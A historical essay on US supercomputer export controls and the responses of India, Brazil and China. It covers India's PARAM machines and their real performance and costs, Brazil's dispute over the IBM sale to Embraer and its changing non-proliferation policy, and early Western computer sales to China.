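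C-DAC tells a simpler story. *Supercomputing in India* (Kuvelkar, 2019), a presentation by one of its directors, says that India planned to buy a weather computer, the United States denied the sale, and the government set up C-DAC. Other accounts disagree about which computer it was. *100,000,000,000 Barks And Bytes*, a 1998 article in the magazine Outlook, says Gandhi was reacting to the refusal of a second Cray X-MP, but India ordered that machine after C-DAC had opened. Down To Earth's *Giga hit or mega flop?* (1998) says it was a Y-MP, a later model. Vijay Bhatkar, who led C-DAC in its first decade, told the website CrazyEngineers that the story "has almost become like a legend".

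The legend has some basis, since Washington did turn down the two-processor X-MP/24. But India launched C-DAC even though it already had a signed agreement for a Cray. The negotiations probably affected funding. *High tech competition* (Down To Earth, 1993) quotes R. Narasimha, a former director of NAL, as saying in an interview that Flosolver was meant to be India's first parallel supercomputer but that the laboratory could not get the funds. C-DAC, founded after two years of negotiations over the Cray, received 375 million rupees.

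India would also have had reasons to build its own supercomputers even if Washington had sold it the larger Cray. Foreign supercomputers were expensive, and the safeguards on the weather centre's machine kept most Indian scientists from using it. Goodman and colleagues list both as motives.

### How PARAM 8000 worked

In its first mission, C-DAC had three years to deliver a computer with a peak speed above 1,000 MFLOPS (1 GFLOPS) and get three or four large applications running on it. According to Patnaik, the most powerful computers in India at the time, apart from the Cray, peaked below 10 MFLOPS. India had no chip industry capable of making a fast processor, so C-DAC set out to combine many ordinary ones.

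Each node of PARAM 8000 was an INMOS transputer with its own memory. A node could read only that memory, so any other data had to arrive as messages over the links built into the chip.

In a weather program, for example, the programmer divided the grid covering the atmosphere into blocks and gave one to each node. Each node calculated one time step for its block, then sent the values along the block's edges to the nodes holding the adjoining blocks, since the air at the edge of one block affects the next. A node could start the next time step only once it had its neighbours' values, so a node that finished early had to wait. Large blocks meant fewer messages, but they also left fast nodes idle for longer if the work was uneven.

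Users accessed PARAM through a personal computer, a Sun workstation or a MicroVAX minicomputer, which passed the heavy calculation to PARAM and collected the results. Several people could share PARAM because the system split its nodes into separate groups and gave each user one group.

C-DAC's programming environment, PARAS, made the nodes easier to program, but it could not determine how to divide up an existing program, and automatic tools for doing so were still immature. C-DAC therefore trained more than 200 scientists and engineers in workshops and helped them convert their programs, working with some 20 universities, laboratories and companies. The software for PARAM 8000 and its successor came to over a million lines of code, and the whole effort on the two machines took more than 300 person-years.

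The team had a 64-node prototype after barely two years and took it to CONPAR 90, a parallel computing conference in Zurich. The 256-node machine followed in August 1991, "without time or cost overruns" in Patnaik's words. A government review committee reported in June 1991 that C-DAC had largely kept to its schedule but had fallen short in testing, integration, support software and quality assurance, according to a minister's summary in Parliament of India's *Written Answers* (1993). These weaknesses were mostly in software, which was the part India could not buy. The minister said that C-DAC had fixed them before the completion date.

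### What the speed figures mean

INMOS rated the T805 transputer at 4.25 MFLOPS, so 256 of them had a combined peak of 1,088 MFLOPS, just over the mission's target. In applications, PARAM 8000 sustained 100 to 200 MFLOPS, or roughly 9 to 18 per cent of the peak.

Patnaik also reports that many applications scaled very well, meaning that adding nodes increased the speed almost in proportion. If so, the nodes cannot have spent most of their time waiting for messages from each other, and most of the loss must have come from inside the nodes, each of which delivered only 0.4 to 0.8 MFLOPS on real programs. C-DAC seems to have reached the same conclusion, because early in 1992 it judged the transputer underpowered and started looking for a faster processor.

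PARAM 8000's peak speed was more than four times that of the weather centre's Cray X-MP/14, which peaked at about 235 MFLOPS, but in use the two were much closer. The Cray would have matched PARAM's sustained speed by running at between 43 and 85 per cent of its own peak. A program that worked through long rows of numbers might have managed that on a vector computer like the Cray, but one that jumped about in memory would not. PARAM 8000 was thus roughly comparable to the Cray on problems that suited it, a considerable achievement for a team that had started almost from scratch three years earlier.

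Two popular claims go well beyond that. The first is that PARAM 8000 was 28 times as powerful as the Cray India had wanted. That ratio of peak speeds belongs to a later model, PARAM 8600. Halan's newsletter describes the PARAM 8600 as having 256 parallel and 64 sequential processors, which matches Patnaik's description of four transputers handling messages for each Intel i860 processor.

The 6 GFLOPS reported for PARAM 8600 looks overstated, even as a peak. Patnaik rates the i860 at 60 MFLOPS, which gives 3.8 GFLOPS for 64 of them. Including the transputers raises the total to 4.9 GFLOPS, about 21 times the peak of a one-processor Cray X-MP. On real programs, a 16-node PARAM 8600 sustained 100 to 200 MFLOPS. If 64 nodes had run four times as fast, they would have reached 400 to 800 MFLOPS, about two to three and a half times the X-MP's peak.

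In the one direct comparison, however, PARAM was slower. Outlook reported that the meteorological department's PARAM 8600 needed 55 minutes to analyse a day's weather, while "the American Cray" needed 25. This is a single data point, and the article gives neither the number of nodes nor the Cray's model. Weather codes also suit vector processors well. But Outlook was praising C-DAC and had no reason to make PARAM look slow.

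The prototype ranked second, behind an American machine, among the computers whose makers ran tests at the Zurich conference. The other claim, that it ranked second in the world in 1990, overstates this result. With 64 nodes, its peak was 272 MFLOPS, less than a third the peak of the four-processor X-MP at NCAR in Colorado.

### What the first mission cost

Accounts of PARAM often give its development cost as about $12 million. Patnaik converts the budget of 375 million rupees to that figure, which implies a rate of 31 rupees to the dollar, the rate in the mid-1990s when the survey appeared. In 1988, when the government approved the budget, a dollar cost about 14 rupees, so the budget was worth around $27 million. The rupee fell over the next three years, so C-DAC's actual spending was worth somewhat less in dollars, though still well above $12 million.

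The rupee figures vary less. Kuvelkar gives a planned budget of 300 million rupees, and Down To Earth reported in 1993 that C-DAC had spent 370 million. The magazine compared this with the price of an advanced Cray, which was up to 300 million. It later reported that India had paid about 200 million for the X-MP/14, so the mission cost a little less than two of those machines. For that money India got a design it could reproduce and a trained staff of 200, but users had to rewrite their programs to run them on the new computer.

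### New processors, 1992 to 1998

C-DAC designed PARAM 8600 so that PARAM 8000 owners could upgrade by replacing the processor boards, and it kept the PARAS environment so that existing programs would carry over. Sixteen of the new nodes sustained about the same speed as 256 of the old ones, and almost all of that gain came from Intel's chip.

In 1993 C-DAC began a second mission, to build a machine by 1998 with a peak speed of 1 teraflops (1,000 GFLOPS), a thousand times the first mission's target. Its first product, PARAM 9000, appeared at the Supercomputing '94 exhibition in Washington. The nodes plugged into a switching network, so the design was no longer tied to one processor and C-DAC could adopt faster chips as they came on the market. The first version used Sun's SuperSPARC II. The network could connect any node to any other at the same distance, so programmers did not have to think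 about which nodes were neighbours.

PARAM 9000 could also run either as a single parallel computer, with a slimmed-down C-DAC operating system on most nodes, or as a group of ordinary Sun workstations. According to a C-DAC profile, the centre had switched to the second approach by the late 1990s because commercial workstations had become powerful and fast networks could link them.

PARAM 10000, which C-DAC unveiled in Pune on 28 March 1998, followed that approach. C-DAC and the government gave its peak as 100 GFLOPS. Its UltraSPARC-II chips ran at 300 MHz and completed at most two floating-point operations per cycle, so reaching that peak would take about 167 chips. Frontline's *Towards teraflops* (1998) reported 48 nodes, which would need between three and four chips each, but Outlook reported 24, which would need about seven. Neither article gives the number of chips per node, so the size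 of the machine shown that day is uncertain.

| Machine | Year | Main processor | Quoted peak | Reported speed in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARAM 8000 | 1991 | INMOS T800/T805 | 1.09 GFLOPS (256 nodes) | 100 to 200 MFLOPS |
| PARAM 8600 | 1992 | Intel i860 | 6 GFLOPS (64 nodes) | 100 to 200 MFLOPS on 16 nodes; weather analysis in 55 minutes |
| PARAM 9000 | 1994 | Sun SuperSPARC II | 12 GFLOPS (200 nodes) | No published measurement by 1996 |
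| PARAM 10000 | 1998 | Sun UltraSPARC-II | 100 GFLOPS | Weather analysis in under 4 minutes |

PARAM 10000 did the same weather analysis in 3 minutes and 40 seconds, about seven times as fast as the Cray. If that Cray was the X-MP/14, PARAM's peak speed was more than 400 times as high. The program may have used only some of PARAM's nodes, but the gap suggests that quoted peaks are a poor measure of what a weather service gained.

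The second mission also fell short of its goal, reaching a tenth of the intended speed. C-DAC's managers argued that they had delivered a teraflops design and only needed to add nodes to reach full speed. Bhatkar estimated that this would cost at least 2 billion rupees, which C-DAC did not have. C-DAC finished a teraflops machine, PARAM Padma, at the end of 2002.

### Imported chips

Patnaik wrote of the first two PARAMs that "only the chips were imported", which is accurate but leaves out how much depended on the chips. C-DAC designed the boards and wrote the system software, and from PARAM 9000 onwards it built its own network, PARAMNet. In tests that C-DAC (2002) ran in Moscow, standard NASA programs took significantly less time over PARAMNet than over Fast Ethernet, the commercial alternative. But each large jump in node speed came with a new processor from a British or American company.

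C-DAC could buy these processors because their makers sold them in large numbers for workstations and embedded equipment, and because American rules mainly targeted complete computers above a given speed. C-DAC still worried about its supply. According to Outlook, Sun shipped the chips for PARAM 10000 in mid-January 1998. In February, the United States lowered the limit on computing power for India and some 50 other countries from 7,000 to 2,000 MTOPS. P. R. Eknath, C-DAC's chief technical officer, called the timing "a gamble" and said the centre could have ordered a year or two earlier but had waited on purpose, since chips doubled in speed every 18 months.

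C-DAC may not have come as close to losing the chips as the magazine implied. One UltraSPARC-II had a peak of 600 MFLOPS and would have rated far below 2,000 MTOPS by itself, so a licence requirement might not have applied to processors sold on their own. Eknath's remark is more useful for understanding the trade-off a state faces. It can stockpile chips against a future embargo and end up with slow ones, or wait for the fastest and depend on the supplier until delivery.

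### Four sister projects

Four other Indian institutions built parallel computers in the same years, three of them in fields that American licensing officers worried about.

NAL continued developing Flosolver. The early versions used the same family of Intel chips as personal computers, while the third, from 1993, had eight i860s and sustained over 15 MFLOPS. This was far slower than PARAM, but the machine could calculate the aerodynamic forces on an entire aircraft, modeled as some 6,000 panels, in under an hour. It mainly ran a weather forecasting code. NAL's engineers also adapted a global weather model that had been running on a Cray, so by the mid-1990s an Indian machine could do a version of the forecasting for which India had originally sought an American supercomputer.

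The Bhabha Atomic Research Centre (BARC) in Bombay, India's main nuclear laboratory, built a parallel computer called ANUPAM. BARC's scientists had been using old Norwegian minicomputers and estimated that they needed 200 MFLOPS of sustained speed. After talks with C-DAC in 1991 and 1992, the centre decided to assemble its own machine from standard i860 boards supplied by the Indian company Wipro. The machine started with eight nodes and was expanded to 32.

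Patnaik's figures for ANUPAM support the idea that most of the speed was lost inside the processors. Eight nodes multiplied large matrices at 106 MFLOPS, which was 88 per cent of eight times the speed of a single node. One node working alone must therefore have managed about 15 MFLOPS, although BARC rated it at 100. Passing messages between nodes reduced the machine's speed by 12 per cent, whereas a single node ran about 85 per cent below its rating.

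ANUPAM poses the greatest problem for export control of any of the Indian machines. American licences were meant to keep supercomputers away from users like BARC, which now had one with no outside inspectors and no usage logs for a foreign government. With 24 nodes, it sustained over 160 MFLOPS on one air-flow program. Supplying a Cray under safeguards would not necessarily have prevented this, since BARC could have bought the boards anyway.

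India's Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO) started PACE in August 1988 to calculate the aerodynamics of aircraft, including the Light Combat Aircraft. *Parallel Processing for Supercomputing Speeds*, by PACE's designers Neelakantan, Ghosh and colleagues (1993), describes a machine with up to 128 Motorola processors in clusters of eight. The designers also developed their own floating-point chip, ANUCO, which raised the speed of a node from 0.33 to 0.75 MFLOPS. India generally bought its processors, and PACE went back to doing so with a version that used imported SPARC processors and reached about 4 MFLOPS per node.

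The PACE team measured its machine with Linpack, a standard test that solves a large set of simultaneous equations. Four SPARC nodes reached 15 MFLOPS, about half the speed of a Cray-1S according to the paper. The comparison favors PACE because its result came from a problem with 1,000 equations and the Cray's from one with 100. Parallel computers do better on larger problems because each node has more work between messages. The older 128-processor version of PACE, for example, reached 35 MFLOPS on large problems and only 10 on smaller ones.

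The Centre for Development of Telematics (C-DOT), which designed telephone exchanges, developed CHIPPS. Its contract of February 1988 called for a machine for weather forecasting and radio astronomy with a peak speed of 640 MFLOPS and a sustained speed of 200 MFLOPS. A central controller sent the same program to every processor, and each ran it on different data. This made CHIPPS simple to program but less flexible than PARAM.

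India spread its engineers thinly across five teams working on similar machines, often with the same Intel chip. Outlook described a "rat-race" among the institutions, with hardly any coordination. Competition may have sped up the work, and DRDO was due to unveil a 30 GFLOPS machine in August 1998. But each team had to write its own message-passing software and debugging tools, and all of them were short of people to write software.

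### Who bought PARAM

C-DAC's charter was to bring "internationally competitive" parallel computers into commercial production, according to Bhatkar (1990), in *Parallel computing*. It started well, selling 20 PARAMs in India and four abroad by October 1993. A PARAM typically cost $350,000, while most Crays cost millions. DRDO and BARC, by contrast, sold their machines almost entirely to sister laboratories.

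Sales then slowed sharply. Goodman and colleagues counted more than 30 installations in 1995. Business Standard's *C-Dac Develops Supercomputer* (1996) reported 32 sales by November of that year. Only two were of the current model, and they went to the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research and the government's National Informatics Centre. Outlook reported in March 1998 that C-DAC had made 35 machines. At $350,000 each, 32 machines would have brought in about $11 million, less than half of the first mission's budget at the 1988 exchange rate. This estimate is rough because prices varied with the number of nodes, but PARAM clearly did not pay for itself as a product.

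The foreign sales were small and partly political. The best customer was the Institute of Computer Aided Design in Moscow, which received a PARAM 8000 in 1991-92, a SuperSPARC machine in 1996-97 and a small PARAM 10000 in 2000. It got them through a scientific cooperation programme between the two governments, not on the open market. Universities in Canada and Germany bought one machine each, and other reports also list buyers in Britain and France.

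None of these reports mentions a sale to Iran, Iraq or Libya, which American critics had feared. In April 1995 India, which had complained for a decade about controls on supercomputers, put parallel supercomputers on its own list of goods that need an export licence.

A lack of software put off many industrial buyers. Critics told Outlook that whoever bought a PARAM had to write programs for it. Down To Earth made the same point in 1998, adding that American manufacturers spent billions of dollars on system software. C-DAC answered that the market for supercomputers was small everywhere. Both explanations are plausible, and competition from cheaper foreign machines is a third. In 1996 a C-DAC executive expected no challenge from Cray's arrival in India, but by 1998 Eknath complained that American companies were selling far below their list prices and would go down to a twentieth of them "if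 they want to kill us". Eknath was speaking as a competitor, but if he was even partly right, competition from PARAM saved Indian users money on American computers.

C-DAC had more commercial success with by-products. Its software for Indian scripts became a standard for word processing in the country's languages, and it sold control systems to regional electricity grids.

### Outside assessments

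Few outsiders measured the performance of a PARAM. In their regular guide, *Overview of Recent Supercomputers*, van der Steen and Dongarra (1996) found no measured results for the PARAM 9000. They thought the quoted 60 MFLOPS per processor was "rather optimistically estimated" and doubted that a node would reach half of that in practice. However, they praised the range of software and the capacity of the network, and thought the system might be good value.

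*Parallel computing in India* (Kahaner, 1996), an assessment from a technology-monitoring group in Tokyo, credited India with "significant strides". But much of its factual material came from Patnaik, so its agreement with the Indian survey is not independent confirmation.

The American government was more sceptical. In September 1998 GAO reported that India, like China and Russia, still built computers in small numbers, and that they were lower in quality and power than American, Japanese and European ones. Energy Department officials believed PARAM machines could perform at about 2,000 MTOPS. The officials had asked to test the machines but were denied access.

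That estimate is hard to reconcile with C-DAC's claims. C-DAC said in 1994 that it could reach 10,000 MTOPS by the end of 1995, and PARAM 10000 had been on display for six months when GAO reported. The officials may have been thinking of an earlier model or discounting figures they had not been allowed to check. Even the low estimate mattered for the controls, because it fell within the range that the Energy Department considered more useful to Indian weapons designers after the May 1998 tests.

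C-DAC was open about PARAM's possible military uses. One of its advisers, Group Captain M. M. Sharma, told Outlook that PARAM could simulate nuclear explosions, help make warheads smaller and shorten missile development. His remarks, made weeks before the nuclear tests, were a sales pitch and are not evidence that anyone had used a PARAM to prepare for them.

J. Srihari Raju, an Indian observer of the industry, told Frontline that ever faster desktop computers were squeezing out special-purpose machines. He said the question was whether PARAM could win a place in what remained of the market, and dismissed the rest as "just patriotism."

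### Did the Indian machines loosen the controls?

The Indian policy analyst V. Siddhartha made a larger claim for the programme in a presentation to industrialists in December 1995. The revised version, *Regimes of Denial and our Required Responses to Them* (Siddhartha, 1996), argues that foreign controls increasingly ruled out buying advanced technology and that Indian industry would have to make it. In his account, each Indian advance in the nuclear and missile fields had led the supplier states to tighten their rules. They drew up lists of controlled nuclear exports after India's nuclear test of 1974 and strengthened their missile technology regime after the second launch of the Agni missile in 1992.

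In the presentation, Siddhartha treats supercomputers as the opposite case, under the heading "Reverse impact of a denial regime". Two columns list Indian and American events. Indian institutions start building parallel computers, and the US Office of Naval Research sends an official to a conference in Bangalore in December 1992 to assess the machines. In 1993 the United States licenses workstations for several Indian institutions. C-DAC exhibits PARAM in Washington in November 1994, and in October 1995 the United States relaxes its controls on computer exports to India "markedly". Siddhartha concludes with "Strength respects strength", a saying of A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, the head of India's missile programme.

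Most of the American steps have other explanations, although the sequence is suggestive. Workstation makers had been lobbying against the old limit. The review that led to the 1995 relaxation began as preparation for talks with Japan, and the new rule loosened controls for most of the world. Siddhartha also misidentifies the company that went bankrupt in March 1995. It was Cray Computer Corporation, which Seymour Cray had founded after leaving Cray Research and which had never been part of the Indian negotiations.

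The argument can be tested more directly against the study behind the relaxation, which set out its reasoning. To find the lowest limit that could still be enforced, Goodman and colleagues counted both the computers a country of concern could buy and those it had built itself. They surveyed India's, Russia's and China's computers for that purpose. An Indian breakthrough could therefore, in principle, have forced the limit up.

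In practice, commercial computers from the United States and its allies set the floor. The study's figure for mid-1995 was at least twice the roughly 2,000 MTOPS that American officials credited PARAM with three years later. By that reckoning, Washington would have reached the same number even if India had never built a computer. The chips mattered more than the state that used them, though PARAM showed that a state could turn uncontrolled chips into a useful machine and may have made the case easier to argue.

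This also explains the contrast with the nuclear and missile cases better than respect for strength does. Reprocessing plants and rocket engines had few civilian buyers, so suppliers lost little by tightening their rules after an Indian advance, whereas fast processors had millions of buyers, most of them in the suppliers' own countries. And if Indian strength had loosened the controls in 1995, it is hard to explain why Washington lowered the limit for India again in February 1998, a month before C-DAC unveiled its fastest machine and three months before India's nuclear tests provided a new reason to do so.

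## Brazil: the IBM machine for Embraer and the diplomatic response

Brazil, like India, spent years negotiating with Washington over supercomputers. Its main response was diplomatic. It bought from whichever supplier would sell, and during the 1990s it accepted nuclear inspections and joined agreements that American critics had faulted it for not joining. The dispute that drew the most criticism concerned a small order that Embraer, the Brazilian aircraft manufacturer, placed with IBM.

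Brazil did buy supercomputers in these years. Its trade negotiator, Paulo-Tarso Flecha de Lima, arranged the purchase of a Cray in 1988, after a two-year campaign to loosen the American controls. A year later Brazil bought its second machine from Japan, which reportedly infuriated the American ambassador. Flecha de Lima recalled in the 1994 Christian Science Monitor article *A Jobs-Seeking US Tries To Ease Trade Sanctions* that the Brazilians were "fed up and exhausted" with the talks. Like the Indian sale, both purchases suggest that the joint American and Japanese ban Milhollin described was not absolute.

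### The protected computer market

Brazil began building its own computer industry before these disputes, not in response to them. In 1972 the government set up a commission to coordinate electronic data processing, and over the next decade the government largely reserved the small-computer market for Brazilian firms. It wanted the country to master digital electronics and depend less on foreign suppliers. It banned imports of small computers in 1982, and Congress wrote the policy into law in 1984, about two years before the Cray negotiations began.

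According to Forbes (1986), when the import ban came in, an engineering teacher named Elias began making personal computers from IBM's technical manuals in the basement of a supermarket in Diadema, an industrial suburb of São Paulo. His company, Microtec, became Brazil's biggest producer. Another firm, Unitron, cloned Apple's Macintosh. According to *Brazil's "Reserved Market" Policy*, a personal recollection of the period, by 1986 the government's computer agency approved new hardware only if it ran an operating system developed in Brazil or licensed from a local competitor. The agency also pushed designers towards Intel's 8088 processor, which the company Elebra had promised to make locally within a few years.

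Brazilian firms could therefore build and program personal computers, but they relied on foreign designs and, for the time being, foreign processors. Embraer did its calculations on an IBM mainframe. Brazil might still have built a supercomputer from imported chips, as India did with PARAM. But the protected market gave private firms more reason to copy a product with many buyers than to develop one with very few.

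### Two processors for an aircraft maker

Neagle (1989) reported in *U.S. Export Of Supercomputers To Brazil Bogged Down In Dispute* that, by August 1989, an argument over how Brazil might use American supercomputers was delaying their export. Most of the public detail about the Embraer order comes from Gary Milhollin, who campaigned against the sale in at least three publications.

The order, which Milhollin described in The Washington Post (1990), was for two vector processors worth $400,000. Embraer would attach them to the mainframe it already had, bringing the whole system up to supercomputer speed. Cray was asking 25 times as much, $10 million, for the machine it had built for Bangalore.

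Milhollin cited the low price as a reason to refuse the sale. He argued that American inspectors would have to visit Brazil several times a year, and their costs would soon exceed IBM's profit. IBM had sold an estimated 300 vector processors in developed and allied countries, so it hardly needed the Brazilian business. But the small size of the order also limited what a refusal could achieve, since Embraer would keep its mainframe and could run the same programs on it more slowly.

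IBM had a second Brazilian customer, the University of São Paulo, which wanted a machine of 110 MFLOPS. The United States and Japan required safeguards starting at 100 MFLOPS, and a Commerce Department proposal to raise that limit to 150 would have exempted the sale. Milhollin objected that a nuclear institute on the university's campus had secretly built small uranium centrifuges and a plant for extracting plutonium.

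### The objections to Embraer

Embraer owned part of Orbita, a missile company. According to Milhollin, Orbita was trying to turn the Sonda IV, a Brazilian space rocket, into a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead. In January 1988 Libyan arms buyers offered to pay Orbita's development costs in return for long-range missiles and the means to make them. When the United States protested, Brazil publicly rebuffed the protest.

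Embraer also exchanged staff with its neighbour, the air force's Aerospace Technology Center (CTA). West German intelligence believed that CTA had enriched uranium almost to weapons grade. In *The Brazilian Bomb* (New Republic, 1990), Milhollin and his colleague Gerard White wrote that CTA was handling the conversion of the Sonda IV. Milhollin had earlier attributed that work to Embraer and Orbita in the Post. Both accounts may be right. He and White added that Brazil had turned its three earlier Sonda rockets into surface-to-surface missiles, which Iraq, Libya and Saudi Arabia had bought.

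The most damaging objection concerned Iraq. Milhollin's *Must the U.S. Give Brazil and Iraq the Bomb?* (The New York Times, 1990), published four days before Iraq invaded Kuwait, reported that a Brazilian team had been training Iraqi rocket engineers since at least spring 1989. Hugo Piva, a retired general who had directed CTA, led the team, which taught aerodynamics, flight testing and trajectory control. American officials had confirmed Brazilian press reports about it. Milhollin counted Embraer as part of the team. IBM answered that it had no evidence of any relationship between Embraer and Iraq.

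Commerce and State Department officials, who supported the sale, argued that American inspectors could prevent misuse. Milhollin repeated his objection that inspectors could hardly tell aircraft calculations from missile calculations. He added that Brazil had already broken one inspection agreement by refusing to report nuclear equipment it had imported from West Germany.

Brazil's president, Fernando Collor de Mello, soon confirmed part of the Iraq story. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation with President Collor of Brazil* (1990), he told President Bush on 1 October that an air force brigadier with top secret information from his former job had gone to Baghdad. The memorandum does not name the brigadier, but he was presumably Piva. Collor said that a new law now barred such people from passing their knowledge to a foreign power. He did not mention Embraer, so it is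 still unclear whether IBM or Milhollin was right about the company. But if CTA's engineers moved freely between the two organisations, as Milhollin claimed, they could have used Embraer's computer even if Embraer itself had not worked in Iraq.

### An approval that Brazil would not accept

Collor also told Bush that he had sealed a deep shaft that earlier governments had reportedly dug for nuclear tests. Bush asked Brazil to bring fully into force the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America. Collor answered that Brazil wanted to remove the clause allowing "peaceful" nuclear explosions. Neither president raised the IBM sale in the half-hour meeting. The same month, Brazil's science secretary, José Goldemberg, disclosed that the armed forces had been running a secret nuclear weapons effort for 15 years. In November, Brazil and Argentina agreed not to make nuclear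 weapons and to open their secret sites to each other's inspectors.

On 13 December 1990 the White House announced decisions on long-pending applications to export computers to Brazil, India and China. According to Fitzwater (1990), Bush had approved several of them on condition of "stringent safeguards" to keep the machines to peaceful civilian uses. Fitzwater did not say which ones. If the Cray for Bangalore was among them, the next two years of argument over it were about the terms of a sale Bush had already approved in principle.

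Milhollin and Jennifer Weeks reported in New Scientist's *Keeping the Lid on Nuclear Arms* (1991) that Bush had approved the sale of the IBM supercomputer to Brazil over the objections of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Energy Department and Congress. They did not name the buyer, but wrote that Washington had held up the sale because of reports that Brazil was helping Iraq with ballistic missiles, which was the complaint against Embraer.

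According to New Scientist, however, Brazil would not promise to keep the machine out of military work or not to transfer it to another country. As of August 1991, the United States had approved the sale but Brazil had not accepted the conditions. It is uncertain whether the two governments later agreed on terms and whether IBM ever delivered the processors.

Embraer's military business may explain the refusal. *The Brazilian Export Control System* (Zaborsky, 2003) lists the company among Brazil's three largest arms firms. A promise of purely civilian use would have ruled out using the new processors for Embraer's military aircraft as well as for missiles.

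The approval came within weeks of the agreement with Argentina and looks like a reward for it. Commercial policy probably mattered too. The same package covered applications from India and China, which had made no comparable concession, and the White House said a general presumption in favour of exports was needed to keep American firms competitive.

### The rocket list of 1992

Bush launched the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative on the day he announced the computer decisions. Eighteen months later, it produced a new list of missile projects. American exporters would need an individual licence if they learned that their goods would help to design, make or use missiles in one of the listed places. The Brazilian Embassy in Washington (1992) reported on 11 June that the list included the Sonda III, the Sonda IV, several Brazilian missiles and the VLS satellite launcher. The other entries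 were for China, India, Iran, the Middle East, North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa.

A special note in the regulation acknowledged Brazil's progress. In December 1991 Brazil had signed an agreement opening all its nuclear activities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and it was drafting an export control law and planning to move its space projects to a civilian agency. But the note restated that American policy allowed no exports in support of any Brazilian missile or space launcher.

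Brazil's ambassador in Washington, Rubens Ricúpero (1992), thought this unfair. On 17 July, in *Cable from Ambassador Ricúpero to Brazilian Foreign Ministry*, he suggested that Collor's next letter to Bush express Brazil's "disappointment". He thought stricter controls were inconsistent with Brazil's "clear progress" on non-proliferation, at home and in its international commitments. His complaint was about rockets, and the regulation did not single out supercomputers, although it could presumably have covered one intended for work on a listed rocket.

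Ricúpero's complaint had some merit, but Brazil had signed its most important commitments and not yet put them into force. His own ministry had recognised the problem. After the American undersecretary of state Reginald Bartholomew visited Brasília, the Brazilian Foreign Ministry (1992) told the embassy that the new understanding should bring Brazil "specific benefits". To get them, Brazil would have to ratify the IAEA agreement and pass its export control bill. Supercomputers were on the agenda for the visit and the planned follow-up talks. The archive dates the cable 5 June, but the cable places Bartholomew's late-April visit in the previous month, so the ministry probably sent it on 6 May.

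In early July, Barbara Tobias, who headed the science section at the US embassy in Brasília, gave a similar explanation. She said the list had caused a dispute inside the US government and was an initial reaction to requests from Congress. She thought bringing the IAEA agreement into force might be enough to get Brazil off the list. The Brazilian Foreign Ministry (1992) recorded its official's reply that other members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, the group of states that coordinate limits on missile exports, had not drawn up such a list.

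The two governments also disagreed about inspections. CoCom had by then chosen Brazil as one of five countries for closer cooperation, which could bring easier licensing if Brazil tightened its own export controls. When an American team came to discuss this in September 1992, the Brazilians said that, in their experience, only the United States asked to inspect goods after delivery. They could understand a check that the buyer still had the goods, but not a check on how a friendly country was using them (Brazilian Foreign Ministry, 1992). One Brazilian representative, who was not stating an official position, objected that such visits amounted to enforcing American law on Brazilian firms in Brazil, though he thought some might be acceptable as part of a contract. India had made a similar objection in its Cray negotiations, and the same concern may have been one reason Brazil refused the terms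 for the IBM machine.

### Why Brazil changed its policy

Brazil and Argentina set up a joint agency in July 1991 to inspect nuclear sites in both countries and keep an inventory of their nuclear material. Milhollin and Weeks pointed out that either country could stop cooperating with mutual inspections whenever it chose. Their agreement with the IAEA that December added an international obligation, though it let both countries protect technological secrets and develop reactors for submarines. Brazil ratified the Treaty of Tlatelolco without reservations in 1994 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1998.

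Foreign suppliers had some influence on these decisions. Milhollin and Weeks, who favoured pressure from suppliers, said it had helped bring about the 1990 agreement and cited the delayed IBM sale as one example. But Germany probably had more leverage than IBM. It was a key supplier to Brazil's nuclear programme, and it announced in 1990 that it would stop nuclear exports to countries that did not accept inspection of all their nuclear activities.

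Most of the other causes were political and began earlier. Brazil and Argentina had settled a dispute over the Plata river basin in 1979 and signed a series of nuclear agreements during the 1980s. Military rule in Brazil ended in 1985, and the constitution of 1988 banned the military use of nuclear energy. The supercomputer disputes cannot have started this process, though they may have sped it up. Lima, Hirst and colleagues (1994), in *Realinhamento, Autonomia e Cooperação Equilibrada*, argue that Collor's measures were meant to reduce the armed forces' political influence and to make international commitments on non-proliferation. Inspectors in military nuclear plants were useful to a civilian president pursuing the first aim, even if no foreign supplier offered anything in return.

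Domestic politics also slowed the new policy. In December 1990 a congressional committee, with the military's support, voted against admitting the IAEA to Brazil's nuclear research sites. Collor had little support in Congress and lost the presidency through impeachment. His successors still carried the policy through, which suggests it did not depend on one president's wish to please Washington. Lima and Hirst describe the American response to Brazilian concessions in these years as "too late and too little".

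Access to technology was a clearer motive in Brazil's missile policy. In October 1991 Collor wrote to Bush that he would put the space programme under a civilian agency and that an American-led consortium would probably launch Brazil's first satellite. He expected further cooperation in space to follow, according to the summary of the letter (Collor 1991, *Letter from President Collor to President Bush on the Brazilian Space Program*). Zaborsky writes that Brazil abandoned its ballistic missiles in the early 1990s because the threat from Argentina had faded, Brazilian engineers were struggling with long-range engines and guidance, and the government hoped that joining the missile regime would bring technology for the VLS.

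The Clinton administration made that exchange explicit in 1993. It would not support space launchers in countries outside the regime, but would consider exports to members' peaceful launch programmes case by case. Brazil had to give up missiles able to carry 500 kilograms more than 300 kilometres in order to join, and Washington agreed to its entry in 1995. The VLS still failed in 1997, 1999 and 2003. In an earlier cable, the Brazilian Foreign Ministry had blamed the launcher's delays on shortages of money and staff as well as foreign restrictions.

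## China: supervised imports, the Galaxy machines and home-made processors

China had tested nuclear weapons since 1964, so it could not improve its access to computers by promising not to build such weapons, as Brazil did. As a communist state, it also came under CoCom's embargo. China still bought large Western computers from the 1970s onwards, some of them under foreign supervision, and its army built computers for the weapons programme.

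### Computers for the oil industry

In 1968 the American delegation to CoCom opposed exporting any computer on the committee's control list to China, because computers could improve nuclear warheads and the accuracy of missiles. *Computers for China* (Gong, 2025) uses archives from several countries to show how this position weakened as Japan, Britain and France competed for Chinese orders. By March 1975, computers were the only one of 42 items still under a special CoCom procedure that treated China more strictly than the Soviet Union.

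The American firm Burroughs applied that year to sell China a B-7700, a large mainframe with uses from hydraulic engineering to metallurgy. A board of cabinet secretaries rejected the sale in September, judging the machine too sophisticated. The Ford administration was holding China and the Soviet Union to the same limits for the sake of détente. When Vice Premier Deng Xiaoping complained in December, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger explained that neither country could have a computer that performed ten million operations a second.

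Control Data's Cyber 172 was just as sophisticated, by Gong's account, but it would be used only to process seismic data in the search for offshore oil. The company's French subsidiary had signed a $6.7 million contract for a Cyber computer, and the French government, which hoped for Chinese oil, pressed Washington to approve the sale.

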